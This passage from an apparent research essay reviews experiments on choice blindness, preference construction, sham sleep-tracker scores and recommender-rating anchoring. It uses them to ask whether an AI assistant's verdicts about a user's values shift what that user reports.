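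This is good evidence that "blindness" is often the wrong word, though the conditions made swaps easier to notice than in the earlier experiments. Participants looked at each photograph for five seconds before explaining their choice, and they saw eight swaps rather than two or three. Only ten of the 41 mentioned the first swap. Participants were also guessing which photograph had scored higher in a competition, which is a judgment about other people's taste.

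Whether people speak up also depends on whom they would be contradicting. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues ran a similar task with 77 students (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*) and interrupted two-thirds of them with a fake computer error. An actor playing the researcher then fixed it, appearing either confident or helpless. At the next swap, 44% of students with the helpless researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those with the confident one. By the last swap, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2013 result in which people detected 33% of swaps without help and 80% when an interviewer guided them through a detailed description of how they had chosen.

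The opinions people report can shift because they have lost track of what they think or because they are being polite. The difference matters little at first to a developer who sees only what they write. But people who are being polite still hold their original opinion, and a better question can recover it.

### Preferences that form during the answer

Sometimes there may be no finished opinion to recover. Preference construction means forming a preference in the course of being asked or choosing, instead of reading off one that already exists. The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in 1971 studied pairs of bets like these:

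- Bet A: 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1.
- Bet B: 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50.

On average, Bet A pays (35 × $4 − 1 × $1) ÷ 36 = $3.86, and Bet B pays (11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50) ÷ 36 = $3.85. When people choose between such bets, they often take A, the safer one, but when they name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they often ask more for B.

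Suppose Ines chooses bet A over bet B, but values A at $3.75 and B at $6. A dealer could sell her B for $6, let her swap it for A, and then buy A from her for $3.75. She would end up with no bet and $2.25 less than she started with, having agreed to every step. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students put the higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in 1979, partly by paying people real money, but reproduced it.

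One explanation is that the question changes what people attend to. People who are choosing think mainly about the chance of winning, while people who are setting a price start from the $16 and adjust down too little, an error known as anchoring. Ines's job offers could produce the same pattern. If a friend asks which job she would choose, she may think first of leaving at five. If the friend asks what salary would persuade her to join the freight company, she may think first of money and name a sum the company has already offered.

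If Ines forms a preference while answering a question, her answer can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way a remembered date can, because she has no earlier preference to report. Her answer can still be informative, because she forms it from lasting attitudes, such as a dislike of debt or of managing people. A useful test is whether she gives the same answer when the question is worded differently and, if she doesn't, whether she can settle on one answer after someone points out the conflict. What Ines would have said about her values without the assistant may depend on the question, so researchers measuring erosion have to ask people with and without an assistant the same questions in the same words.

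### Whether machines predict people better

If people's statements are this unreliable, a system that has their records might do better. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared how well a computer program and people's friends judged personality. The program's estimates, based only on the pages a person had "liked" on Facebook, correlated at 0.56 with the person's own questionnaire scores, compared with 0.49 for a friend's judgments. Because accuracy was measured against people's own answers, this result cannot show that the program judged personality more accurately than people judged their own. But the program's estimates also predicted some outcomes outside the questionnaire better than people's own scores did.

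Researchers have since tried the same with language models. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about a thousand Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The model predicted participants' answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. It predicted individuals well, but it had two hours of each person's own statements to work from.

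In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, length of life, hardship at work and much else. The study used no interviews. About 2,000 of the people saw one pair again four weeks later.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Share of choices matched |
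|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, allowed to reason first | 68% |
| Perfect knowledge of what most people prefer | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks apart | 74% |
| Perfect knowledge of what this person prefers | 85% |

The two rows about perfect knowledge follow from the model that Abdel Haq and colleagues fitted to their data, in which people answer at random about 30% of the time. A person in this model gives her true preference 70% of the time and picks it by chance in half of the remaining cases, so her answer matches her true preference 85% of the time. Her earlier choice predicts her answer less well than her true preference does, because that choice was partly random too.

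GPT-5.4 therefore predicted people better than another person did, but mainly by identifying what the majority wants. That method cannot exceed 71% accuracy. The gap between 71% and 85% reflects how individuals differ from the majority, and the model closed little of it. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to matters such as money, work and risk, but neither step helped much. Ines's assistant has a year of conversations, which is more like Park and colleagues' interviews, so it might close part of the gap, largely by using what she had told it.

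An assistant that had learned only which job Ines takes could predict that choice perfectly without identifying the value behind it. She may take the library job because she values her evenings, or because she is afraid of failing as a manager. If the freight company then offered her a four-day week, she might change her mind if her reason was her evenings, but she would not if it was fear of failing.

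### Less to lose, or easier to move

This evidence is largely reassuring about people's explanations, since those who explain their choices badly have less to lose. If Ines would have given a stock reason for her choice anyway, little information is lost when she borrows one from the assistant. The evidence is less reassuring about preferences themselves, because choices between life stories, though noisy, contain a good deal of information about the individual that GPT-5.4 could not supply.

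The same findings can also suggest that people's views are easy to change. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that in some experiments people came to like the swapped-in option more within seconds of receiving it. Hall and colleagues' participants argued for views they had just rejected, although nobody had tried to persuade them. Strongly held opinions are harder to change, and participants who doubted the experimenter's competence spoke up more often. How people respond when the source is an AI is a separate question, but these experiments give no reason to expect their statements to stay the same by default.

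For alignment, the second reading matters more, because random errors largely cancel out over many people and errors in one direction do not. Suppose 60% of an assistant's users prefer option X to option Y. If three in ten users answer at random, 57% will still say X, and a developer with enough answers will see which option is more popular. Now suppose everyone answers carefully, but the assistant has guessed Y for all of them, and one in five of those who prefer X accepts that guess. Only 48% will say X, and the developer will get the wrong answer however many people take part.

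## When a tracker's reading overrides how a person feels

Many people wear sleep trackers, which use movement and heart rate to estimate how well they slept. Wearers may see the result before they have noticed how they feel. Researchers can show them an invented result and see whether they describe their own state differently. These experiments are the best tests so far of whether people defer to a device about their inner state. They concern tiredness and stress rather than values, but they bear on Premise 2, which holds that people who see a system's inference shift their own statements towards it.

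### Invented sleep scores

In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia a watch that recorded movement and served as a diary. At each person's usual time of getting up, the watch displayed a made-up score for sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that someone spends asleep. The researchers randomly assigned 31 people to see a good score and 32 to see a bad one. Participants rated their symptoms just before seeing the score, at noon, at 3 p.m. and in the evening, when they came to the laboratory and took two computer tests.

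In the evening, people who had seen a bad result reported being less alert (d = 0.79) and more sleepy or fatigued (d = 0.55) than people who had seen a good one. Here, d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.79 means the average person with a good result reported more alertness than about 79% of those with a bad one. By noon, mood and alertness had already risen more, and sleepiness had fallen more, among those with a good result.

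The computer tests showed much smaller differences, neither statistically significant. One test measured psychomotor vigilance, which is how quickly and reliably a person responds to a signal (d = 0.12). The other measured how strongly sleep-related material draws a person's attention (d = 0.20). Too little sleep slows people's responses, so if a bad result had made participants as sleepy as they reported, they should have done worse on the vigilance test. The two groups did about equally well. The invented result therefore seems to have changed how participants judged or described their state rather than how well they could function.

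That inference is reasonable but uncertain. A study of 63 people could easily miss an effect of half a standard deviation on vigilance. The test may also be poor at detecting this kind of tiredness. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, note that people with insomnia persistently report trouble functioning by day, yet most studies using objective tests find them no sleepier and no less capable than good sleepers. A test that misses their usual tiredness could also miss any extra tiredness caused by a bad score. A popular article by Vance, *The Science of the Placebo Sleep Effect*, describes a 2014 experiment at Colorado College in which students' results on cognitive tests did depend on how rested they believed they were, after researchers told them about a fictitious technique for measuring the quality of their sleep.

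Politeness may also have played a part, as it did in some choice-blindness experiments. Someone whose watch has just shown that she slept badly may feel awkward telling the people who lent it to her that she is wide awake.

On any of these interpretations, the participants' reports shifted, which is all Premise 2 requires. The interpretations differ in how much information was lost. If a bad score made someone feel worse, her report of feeling worse was accurate, just as a statement of someone's values is accurate after those values have really changed. If she felt fine but reported feeling worse, anyone relying on her report learned something false.

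Semler and Harvey had run a similar experiment on 22 university staff and students with insomnia. Each slept with a movement sensor on the wrist and a small bedside display that supposedly received a sleep score from the sensor every morning. The display was a disguised pager, and the researchers had fixed the scores in advance. Over three mornings, every participant saw at least one 1 (poor) and at least one 4 (good) on a five-point scale; people in pilot tests had not believed a 5.

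After a bad score, participants reported more negative thoughts about sleep, at 4.5 on a ten-point scale compared with 3.3 after a good one. They also reported more sleepiness, checked their bodies more for signs of tiredness, and took more precautions, such as napping or cancelling plans. The sensor recorded how long they had actually slept, so Semler and Harvey could compare the effect of the score with the effect of the night. Average sleepiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, came out like this:

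| | Good score | Bad score |
|---|---|---|
| Slept more than 6.5 hours | 3.7 (26 nights) | 4.1 (23 nights) |
| Slept less than 6.5 hours | 3.2 (8 nights) | 4.3 (9 nights) |

People who had slept less but seen a good score reported less sleepiness than people who had slept more but seen a bad one. However, only eight nights combined less sleep with a good score, and after correction for testing four outcomes, the difference in sleepiness was no longer statistically significant, while the differences in body-checking and precautions still were. The precautions matter because a person who cancels her plans after a bad score leaves a record that suggests she was tired, so a system that learned from her behaviour instead of her words would also be misled.

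Both experiments compared good scores with bad ones and had no group without a score, so they cannot show whether bad scores made people feel worse or good scores made them feel better. Semler and Harvey also left out six people who doubted the scores, about a fifth of those otherwise eligible, so their result applies only to people who believed the scores.

Gavriloff and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they had slept, because they wanted the scores to be believable. They evidently expected people who had just recorded their own judgment to be harder to fool. If they were right, asking Ines for her view before showing her the assistant's should help, but perhaps only partly. Participants did give ratings just before the score appeared, and their later ratings diverged anyway. However, those earlier ratings covered how they felt at that moment, not how well they had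 slept.

### The same signal under two names

An assistant's judgment about Ines is more often one possible reading of a real record than a false score, so an experiment with an emotion sensor is closer to her situation.

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, measured the skin conductance of 64 people. Arousal makes people sweat, and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so excitement and dread can both raise the signal. Some participants saw the signal labelled as a measure of being "alert and engaged", others as a measure of being "stressed", and a third group saw no label. The labels significantly influenced which emotions participants perceived in themselves. Participants described testing the system's output, but they still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked.

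That belief seems to be common. In a survey of 188 people that accompanied the experiment, many respondents expected automatic stress and emotion tracking to measure their feelings objectively. The sensor did provide information that participants lacked, since people can't feel their own skin conductance as a number. But that information was about arousal, and the researchers supplied the word "stressed".

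Ines's assistant can make the same leap. If it labels her delay over the freight company's forms "values time at home", when she delayed because she feared failing as a manager, she may accept the label because the delay is real. She would find it hard to catch the mistake by checking the evidence, because the evidence would all be correct.

### Trials in which people kept their own view

Other studies found little or no sign that feedback overrides people's own sense of their sleep. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) asked 54 self-described good sleepers to keep a sleep diary. After a week, they emailed each person an invented score, supposedly calculated from the diary, of either 92 out of 100 with a smiling face or 22 out of 100 with an unhappy one. Among the 46 people with complete data, the score made no significant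 difference to how much their minds raced at bedtime or how they said they slept over the following week. People given a score of 22 reported sleeping about eight minutes longer per night than the week before, and those given a 92 reported about thirteen minutes longer.

The difference in results more likely comes from the method than from healthy sleepers being immune. Robson and colleagues sent a single email, used no device, and did not ask about tiredness the next day, where the earlier experiments had found their effects. They also scored people on a week those people had just documented themselves. Robson and colleagues suggest that healthy sleepers may have some kind of buffer, but their participants averaged 9.28 on a standard questionnaire about sleep problems, on which Semler and Harvey's participants with insomnia averaged 9.6.

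Robson and colleagues also did not seek out people who were trying to improve their sleep. Such people may be more vulnerable. They cite a 2017 paper on "orthosomnia", a term for "a perfectionistic quest for the ideal sleep" driven by tracker data. Some people who pursue it develop sleep problems that need treatment.

The largest trial used real data. Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023), in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, randomly divided 113 people with insomnia symptoms into two groups. For five weeks, both groups wore a Fitbit, and most participants also used a headband that records brain activity. One group saw its data, had a session on why devices and people often disagree about sleep, and received weekly reports that plotted participants' own estimates against the devices'. The other group could not see its data and received general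 education about sleep.

At the start, participants estimated that they slept an average of 39 minutes a night less than the Fitbit recorded. By the end, the gap had shrunk to about 14 minutes in the group that saw the data and about 16 minutes in the group that did not. Deference to the device cannot explain this change, because it was about as large among people who never saw a reading. Spina and colleagues did not ask whether participants considered the devices accurate, so scepticism may partly explain why seeing the data had no extra effect.

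Participants who received the data and guidance scored about two points lower on a 28-point scale of insomnia severity than the other group (d = 0.51), even though the Fitbit showed the two groups sleeping equally long. Some said the information had reduced their worry about sleep. Distress about sleep is part of insomnia, so a person who complains less after seeing her data may be partly cured, and her complaint has not necessarily become less accurate.

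Deferring to real data can also make people's estimates more accurate. Spina and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which Downey and Bonnet woke people with insomnia 27 times a night and told them what the laboratory instruments had recorded. People with insomnia tend to underestimate how much they sleep, but after this feedback the participants' estimates agreed better with the recordings. Deference is harmful only when the system is wrong, or when someone else needs to know what the person would have said without it.

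A trial with office workers in Japan also found benefits. In *The Effects of Objective Push-Type Sleep Feedback on Habitual Sleep Behavior* (Takeuchi, Suwa and colleagues, 2022), 31 employees of an insurance company wore an activity monitor for almost three weeks. About half received a morning message giving their accumulated "sleep debt" and urging them to adjust their day. The timing of their sleep became steadier than the other group's, typically varying from night to night by 46 minutes instead of 61. Relative to how they felt at bedtime, they also reported less sleepiness, fatigue and stiffness on waking than the other group. The two groups' ratings of their own work did not differ.

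The messages went out after nine in the morning, when most participants had probably already rated how they felt on waking. Participants who gave better ratings were therefore unlikely to be just repeating that day's message, and steadier sleep may have caused the better ratings. But the comparison of symptoms included only 27 people, and Takeuchi and colleagues did not collect the same ratings before the messages began, so the groups may have differed from the start.

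These trials limit the conclusions that can be drawn from the sham experiments, but do not refute their results. A believable reading that arrives each morning, just before a person assesses how she feels, can change what she reports for the rest of the day. A score emailed once may have no effect, and people who learn why a device might disagree with them do not automatically adopt its figures.

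### What long-term users describe

Laboratory studies don't follow people wearing a watch for years, so the main evidence on long use is what people say about their own devices. Humphreys, Jensen and Gluchowski (2026), in *It's like a toxic relationship*, interviewed 11 people about disagreements between their trackers and their own impressions. Many trusted the device. One said they would always lean towards trusting the watch because it is "so much more concrete than feeling". Another could no longer tell whether a sleep score had made them feel tired. Others refused to defer to the device, and one said, "I know my body better than that". Two said they had to learn over time to give the readings less weight.

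A running watch both helped and harmed one runner. It showed a faster pace than the runner had thought possible, which made the runner feel strong and healthy. When the pace data turned out to be inaccurate, the runner wondered whether they had ever been able to run that fast.

Some participants also controlled what the device recorded. One took the watch off before late nights so that the sleep graph would still look good, and another sometimes removed it for fear of raising the day's average heart rate. Anyone who later checked the wearers' own accounts against those data would be relying on a record the wearers had edited.

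The interviewers asked specifically about conflict, and a sample of 11 is too small to show how common it is. Interviews with satisfied users give a different picture. For *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You*, Ibrahim, Beaumont and Strohacker (2026) interviewed 17 regular exercisers who wore a Whoop band or an Oura ring. These devices use small variations in the time between heartbeats to calculate a daily "recovery" or "readiness" score. One participant reported being "more in tune with my body now". Another said he now knew how he felt even without the device. A third said she would also know when she needed a rest day, but thought she would feel lost without the score because it confirmed what she already felt.

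These people may well have become better at reading their bodies. One of them described a sensible exercise of looking at a score of 80 and asking what 80 feels like and whether it matches. But deferring to the score would also make them feel in tune with their bodies. If seeing a score of 80 makes someone feel rested, her feelings and her scores will agree more and more, whether or not she has learned to sense anything. To tell the two apart, she would have to write down her guess before looking at the score, often enough to see whether her guesses improve.

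At least one participant stopped making his recovery score the first thing he looked at each morning because he had become anxious about it and his mood rose and fell with it.

### Whether the sense itself weakens

Interoception is the sensing of what is happening inside one's own body, such as a racing heart, hunger or fatigue. How accurately a person senses these things is separate from how much she focuses on them and how much she trusts them. In a common test of accuracy, a person counts her heartbeats without taking her pulse, and researchers compare her count with a recording.

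Someone who checks her watch instead of asking herself whether she is tired has stopped using a skill, but she hasn't necessarily lost it. Premise 3 requires skill loss, and the bodily equivalent would occur only if she still judged her tiredness less accurately than before after taking the watch off.

In *Body-technology interfaces*, Ricci, Martinotti and Chiappini (2026) review research on wearables and virtual reality, and propose the name "tracking dysperception" for an excessive reliance on measurements at the expense of bodily experience. They describe it as a change in attention and trust, and write that no evidence currently demonstrates that self-tracking reduces interoceptive sensitivity. They later refer to such a reduction, but support it with a philosopher's account of how technology amplifies some parts of experience and diminishes others, rather than with a test of interoception.

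Ricci and colleagues expect the effect of feedback to depend on how people use it. Dancers watch themselves in a mirror without losing their sense of where their limbs are, because they attend to both. In one study that the review cites, a mindfulness course raised participants' mindfulness scores more when it included live smartwatch readings. Another study found that people whose attention is strongly drawn to their smartphones report noticing and trusting bodily sensations less. That finding is a correlation and concerns phones, so it is weak evidence about trackers. Ethnographers have also described tracker users who dismissed pain, hunger or exhaustion because the device's reading contradicted it. These users deferred to the device in the moment, but it is unclear whether they became less able to sense their own bodies.

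To settle the matter, researchers would have to take the device away and then test the person. Neither the sleep experiments nor the interviews did this. Robson and colleagues told participants who used trackers to stop using them during the two-week study, but only to keep other scores from interfering. None of the people Humphreys and colleagues interviewed had deliberately paused their use, and the idea frightened several of them. One said that without the watch they would have no reference point for doing well. This fear shows how much people rely on a device, but they could be wrong about what they would lose without it.

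A direct test would be to recruit people who had worn a tracker for years and randomly assign half of them to give it up for a few months. Both groups would then spend some nights in a sleep laboratory, estimate how long they had slept, and perhaps count their heartbeats. If wearing a tracker merely leads to disuse, those who gave it up should soon estimate at least as well as people who had never worn one. If their estimates were still worse after months of practice, that would be evidence of skill loss, unless they were already poor judges of their sleep before they bought the device. The reviewed evidence doesn't justify confidence in either result, so the evidence on trackers currently supports Premise 2 and leaves Premise 3 open.

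### From tiredness to values

Some of these experiments' findings should carry over to values. The participants who deferred were judging something vague and believed the device had better access to it than they did. Ines is in a similar position, because judging how much she values her time at home is no easier than judging how tired she is, and an assistant with a year of her conversations can plausibly seem to have more information than she remembers.

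Gavriloff and colleagues did not need to know how well anyone had really slept to show that the scores changed people's reports. They assigned the scores at random, so the groups should have given similar reports if the scores had no effect. Researchers could use the same method to give people randomly chosen verdicts about their values and see whether the groups' later statements differed, without knowing what those people truly valued.

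However, such an experiment could not show whether the people who deferred had become more or less accurate, because nobody can record whether Ines values her evenings more than a promotion. Researchers can check people's reports about sleep against a recording. Neuroscience News' *Sleep-Wake Perception Intact in Many With Insomnia* describes a team in Switzerland that woke 30 people with insomnia and 30 healthy sleepers up to 12 times in a night, asked whether they had been asleep, and could compare each reply with the laboratory's recordings.

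A review of five studies, summarised in ScienceAlert's *Your Sleep Tracker May Not Know How Well You Actually Slept*, found that readings from wrist-worn trackers accounted for only 2.5% to 16.2% of the differences in how well people felt they had slept. In one of the studies, a Fitbit agreed acceptably with laboratory measurements for 82% of good sleepers but only 39% of people with insomnia. Even a perfect measurement of sleep would not show how refreshed someone feels, and doctors diagnose insomnia mainly from what patients tell them. The reviewers warn that a reassuring reading could delay treatment for a patient who sleeps badly. If the patient also began to describe her nights according to the tracker's scores, her doctor would lose information that the device had not captured.

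Ines would also get a new sleep score tomorrow, and a new night to compare it with, while an assistant's note about her values might stay in its memory for years. Agreeing that she is rested won't make her rested, at least not for long, but she can come to value time at home by living as the assistant's verdict describes. A verdict that was wrong when she first read it could then be right a year later, and no test at that point would reveal the original mistake.

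## How a recommender's guess changes the taste people report

Taste in films or music is closer to values than tiredness is, and no instrument can check what people say about it. Recommender systems suggest films, songs and products, often showing a prediction of how many stars the user would give each one. Researchers have randomly altered these predictions and measured the effect on people's own ratings. These experiments test Premise 2 on stated preferences, though the preferences are for sitcoms, songs and jokes.

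### How a recommender predicts a rating

Item-based collaborative filtering, a common method, treats two shows as similar if the same people tend to rate both high or both low, whatever the shows are about. To predict what Ines would give a sitcom she has not seen, the software finds the most similar shows she has rated and averages her ratings, giving more weight to closer matches. If she gave 5 stars to a show with a similarity of 0.8 and 2 stars to one with a similarity of 0.2, the prediction is (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 4.4 stars. Another popular method, matrix factorisation, describes each user and each show by a short list of numbers learned from past ratings. To predict her rating, the software multiplies each number in Ines's list by the matching number in the show's list and adds up the results. Neither calculation includes a reason why she might like the show.

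Such predictions are less precise than they look. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared seven methods of predicting people's ratings of jokes. The most accurate, item-based filtering, was off by 0.68 stars on average. Assuming that each person would give every joke her usual rating was off by 0.75 stars, so using other people's ratings improved the guess by less than a tenth of a star.

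After Ines watches the sitcom, the service asks her to rate it. Developers use her rating to measure how accurate the prediction was and to calculate later ones, which makes sense only if the prediction did not affect the rating. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) calls it "preference pollution" when the prediction does affect the rating. This definition requires only that the stated preference moved, so it describes a report shift, although the name suggests that the preference itself changed.

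### Ratings after a false prediction

Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and Jingjing Zhang published three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). A 2011 version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes them in detail.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it on a five-star scale. Most of them read that a recommender system expected them to give it a certain rating. The researchers had invented this prediction and randomly set it to 1.5 or 4.5 stars. Among those who read it before the episode, the people shown 4.5 gave the show 3.48 stars on average, and those shown 1.5 gave it 2.78 (d = 0.71). Relative to the spread of answers, this difference is nearly as large as the effect of invented sleep scores on reported alertness. People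 who saw no prediction gave the show 3.22 stars on average.

The second experiment used a real recommender. Each of 197 people rated shows they knew, then watched and rated one they had never seen. Some saw the system's genuine prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no prediction. Because people watched different shows, the researchers subtracted the genuine prediction from each new rating. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the genuine prediction when people had seen a raised number, and 0.12 stars below it when they had seen a lowered one.

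In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes without predictions and then 40 with them. The researchers had altered 30 of the 40 predictions by between half a star and 1.5 stars. Ratings moved further when the alteration was larger, and the relationship was roughly linear.

| | People compared | Gap between high and low predictions | Gap between the ratings people gave | Shift per star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
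| One sitcom, invented predictions | 60 | 3 stars | 0.70 stars | 0.23 |
| Various TV shows, altered predictions | 98 | 3 stars | 0.52 stars | 0.17 |
| Jokes, altered predictions | 61 | 3 stars | 1.06 stars | 0.35 |

In their 2022 review, Adomavicius and colleagues give a typical shift of 0.35 and call the effect robust for films, television, songs and jokes. The direction does seem robust, but the shift for television was only half to two-thirds as large. Perhaps people form a weaker opinion of a joke than of twenty minutes of television, so the number influences them more. Participants also read forty jokes in a row with a number beside each, which may have drawn their attention to the numbers.

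It is also unclear whether high or low predictions change ratings more. In the first experiment, the low prediction lowered ratings more than the high prediction raised them. In the second, among the 102 people who watched the same comedy, the raised prediction had the larger effect. Adomavicius and colleagues attribute such differences to the particular show.

In the second experiment, people who saw the genuine prediction rated their shows, on average, almost exactly as people who saw none did. Joke ratings, however, varied slightly less around the genuine predictions when people could see them (a standard deviation of 0.97 stars) than when they could not (1.07). If that difference is real, displaying a prediction makes the system look more accurate than it is, as Premise 4 suggests. But the jokes without predictions all came last, when participants may have been tired of jokes, and this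 could also explain the difference.

### Whether the enjoyment moved too

A higher rating might mean that someone enjoyed the sitcom more, or that she enjoyed it equally but rated it more generously. In the first experiment, some participants saw the prediction only after the episode had ended, just before they rated it. The prediction could not have changed how much they enjoyed the episode while watching, yet they still gave it 3.43 stars after a high prediction and 2.88 after a low one.

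If seeing the number beforehand had also changed how much people enjoyed the episode, the gap should have been larger for them than for people who saw it afterwards. The gaps were 0.70 and 0.55 stars, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the number probably affects people while they are working out their answer. The effect would then be mainly a report shift, although a group of about 30 people is too small to rule out a modest change in enjoyment. A number seen afterwards might also change how people remember the episode, so that they sincerely believe their new rating.

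Predictions can change the ratings people give from memory. The same 2011 paper describes a 2003 study in which Cosley and colleagues asked people to re-rate films they had rated before. Without a prediction, people were highly consistent. When they saw a false prediction one point above or below their original rating, their new ratings tended to move toward it.

The researchers also tested whether it matters how reliable the system seems. Some participants in the sitcom experiment read that the recommender was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. The gap between high and low predictions then shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that people treat the prediction as information and do not just drift towards whatever number they have seen. But the warning's estimated effect is the difference between the two gaps, 0.45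 stars, which is only about 1.3 times its standard error (the amount by which such a figure typically varies by chance). The sitcom figures alone are weak evidence that a warning helps, though the 2013 paper also concludes that perceived reliability matters.

If people were just being careless or polite, the effect should weaken when their answers cost them money. Adomavicius and colleagues describe experiments from 2018 in which participants could buy songs by naming a price of up to 99 cents. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised the price by almost 20%, even when participants had to listen to a sample first. This doesn't show that they enjoyed the songs more, since someone might pay more only because she takes a high prediction as a sign that a song will grow on her.

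The song prices suggest that relying on revealed preferences won't avoid report shifts. A developer who ignored what people said about the songs and looked only at what they paid would still have recorded the effect of the false predictions. Semler and Harvey's participants, who cancelled plans after a bad sleep score, would have misled an observer in the same way.

### Personal predictions and public averages

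If people follow predicted ratings because they think the system knows something about them, a personal prediction should influence them more than an average of other people's ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared the two in an experiment with jokes, reported in *Effects of Personalized Recommendations Versus Aggregate Ratings on Post-Consumption Preference Responses*. Each biased people's ratings by a similar amount when shown alone. Showing both together did not increase the effect, and the personal prediction then tended to dominate.

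When shown only one number, people followed it just as far when it was not about them, which suggests that much of the effect has little to do with deferring to claims about oneself. It could come from anchoring, or from a belief that the joke must be good if a system or a crowd has rated it highly. The result for both numbers together suggests that people notice the difference when they can compare them, and give more weight to the claim about themselves. A verdict on Ines's values has no public average beside it, so this result may matter less to her than the result for one number alone.

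### Displays that weaken the effect

The 2019 paper tested seven ways of displaying a predicted rating. Participants rated jokes after seeing predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered by one star. A precise number produced the largest gap between ratings after raised and lowered predictions, at 0.80 stars. Displays using stars produced gaps of 0.60 to 0.67, graphical bars about 0.49, and a display with only two possible values 0.45. All seven displays had a statistically significant effect on ratings. After Adomavicius and colleagues allowed for differences between participants, only the two-valued display and the less precise of the two graphical bars had a clearly smaller effect than the precise number.

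A second experiment varied both how people saw the prediction and how they gave their answer. The gap was 0.79 stars when both were numbers and 0.70 when both were graphical, but only 0.49 to 0.55 when the formats differed. Part of the shift therefore seems to come from people reusing a position they have just seen on the same scale, which changes their answer without changing what they think of the joke. This cannot explain the whole shift, because a large gap remained when the formats differed, and the shift also appeared in the song experiments, where people saw stars but answered in cents.

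Leaving out the prediction is the most effective remedy. The 2022 review describes a test in which people saw lists of items presented as recommended for them. Lists with predicted ratings shifted people's later ratings as usual, but lists without them had no discernible effect. A service could therefore suggest a film without affecting its rating, although users would lose a number that might help them choose. Hiding the number only when users rate the film would probably not be enough, since predictions in the television experiments affected ratings even though people watched for at least twenty minutes in between.

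By these standards, Ines is in a poor position, because the assistant gives its verdict as a sentence about what she values and the recruiter asks her for the same kind of sentence. If he asked instead how much more the freight company would have to pay to make up for the longer week, she could not answer by repeating the assistant's words. Judging by the song prices, though, the verdict might still influence her figure.

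### Guesses that are far off

On the simplest account of anchoring, the further a guess is from someone's own view, the more it shifts her answer towards it. The joke ratings fitted this account on average, but individuals varied a great deal. The correlation between the alteration to the predictions and the shift in a person's ratings averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so at least a few people's ratings moved slightly away from the predictions, perhaps only by chance.

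Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Assimilation and Contrast*, argue that ratings can be expected to move either towards the displayed number (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). A laboratory experiment supported their prediction that the outcome depends on how far off the number is.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues, in *Modeling the Assimilation-Contrast Effects in Online Product Rating Systems*, examined 42 million customer ratings from Amazon and Tripadvisor, where people can see the average of earlier ratings before adding their own. They modelled each rating as the user's own opinion of the product plus a distortion caused by earlier ratings, and estimated the shape of that distortion from the data. For films on Amazon, ratings moved towards the existing average when it was no more than two stars below or one star above the user's own opinion. When the average was outside that range,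 ratings moved away from it.

These ratings come from real customers, so they usefully complement laboratory results, but nobody assigned the averages at random. Someone who buys a film with an average of two stars probably has a particular reason to expect to like it, so her generous rating may reflect who buys such films rather than a reaction against the average. The model also has to estimate what each user would have thought without seeing earlier ratings, because the sites do not record it. The experiment by Guo and colleagues is therefore better evidence that contrast exists, and the figures of one and two stars are rough estimates for one kind of product.

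If contrast is real, moderately wrong guesses would pull people furthest from their own view, while worse guesses would pull them less and eventually push them the other way. Suppose Ines's assistant told her that she cares most about having power over other people. She would probably reject this, and might then tell the recruiter more firmly than she otherwise would have that she only wants her evenings free. Her statement would have shifted even though she had not deferred to the assistant. A developer could not correct such statements by subtracting a fixed fraction of the assistant's guess, because for some users the adjustment would go the wrong way.

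Contrast may also be a change in enjoyment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that customers tend to magnify the difference when quality is very different from what they expected. A person expecting a brilliant comedy may really enjoy a mediocre one less, in which case her low rating is accurate. The timing test from the sitcom experiment could settle this. If disappointment causes the contrast, an absurdly high prediction should lower ratings when people see it before the episode, but not when they first see it afterwards.

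### Adverts that people take as descriptions of themselves

All these numbers concern single items, whereas Ines's assistant tells her something about what kind of person she is. Research on advertising comes closer to that. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, studied adverts that companies select based on a person's browsing or shopping. They proposed that someone who knows why she is seeing such an advert will read it as a label for herself, even if the advert does not describe her.

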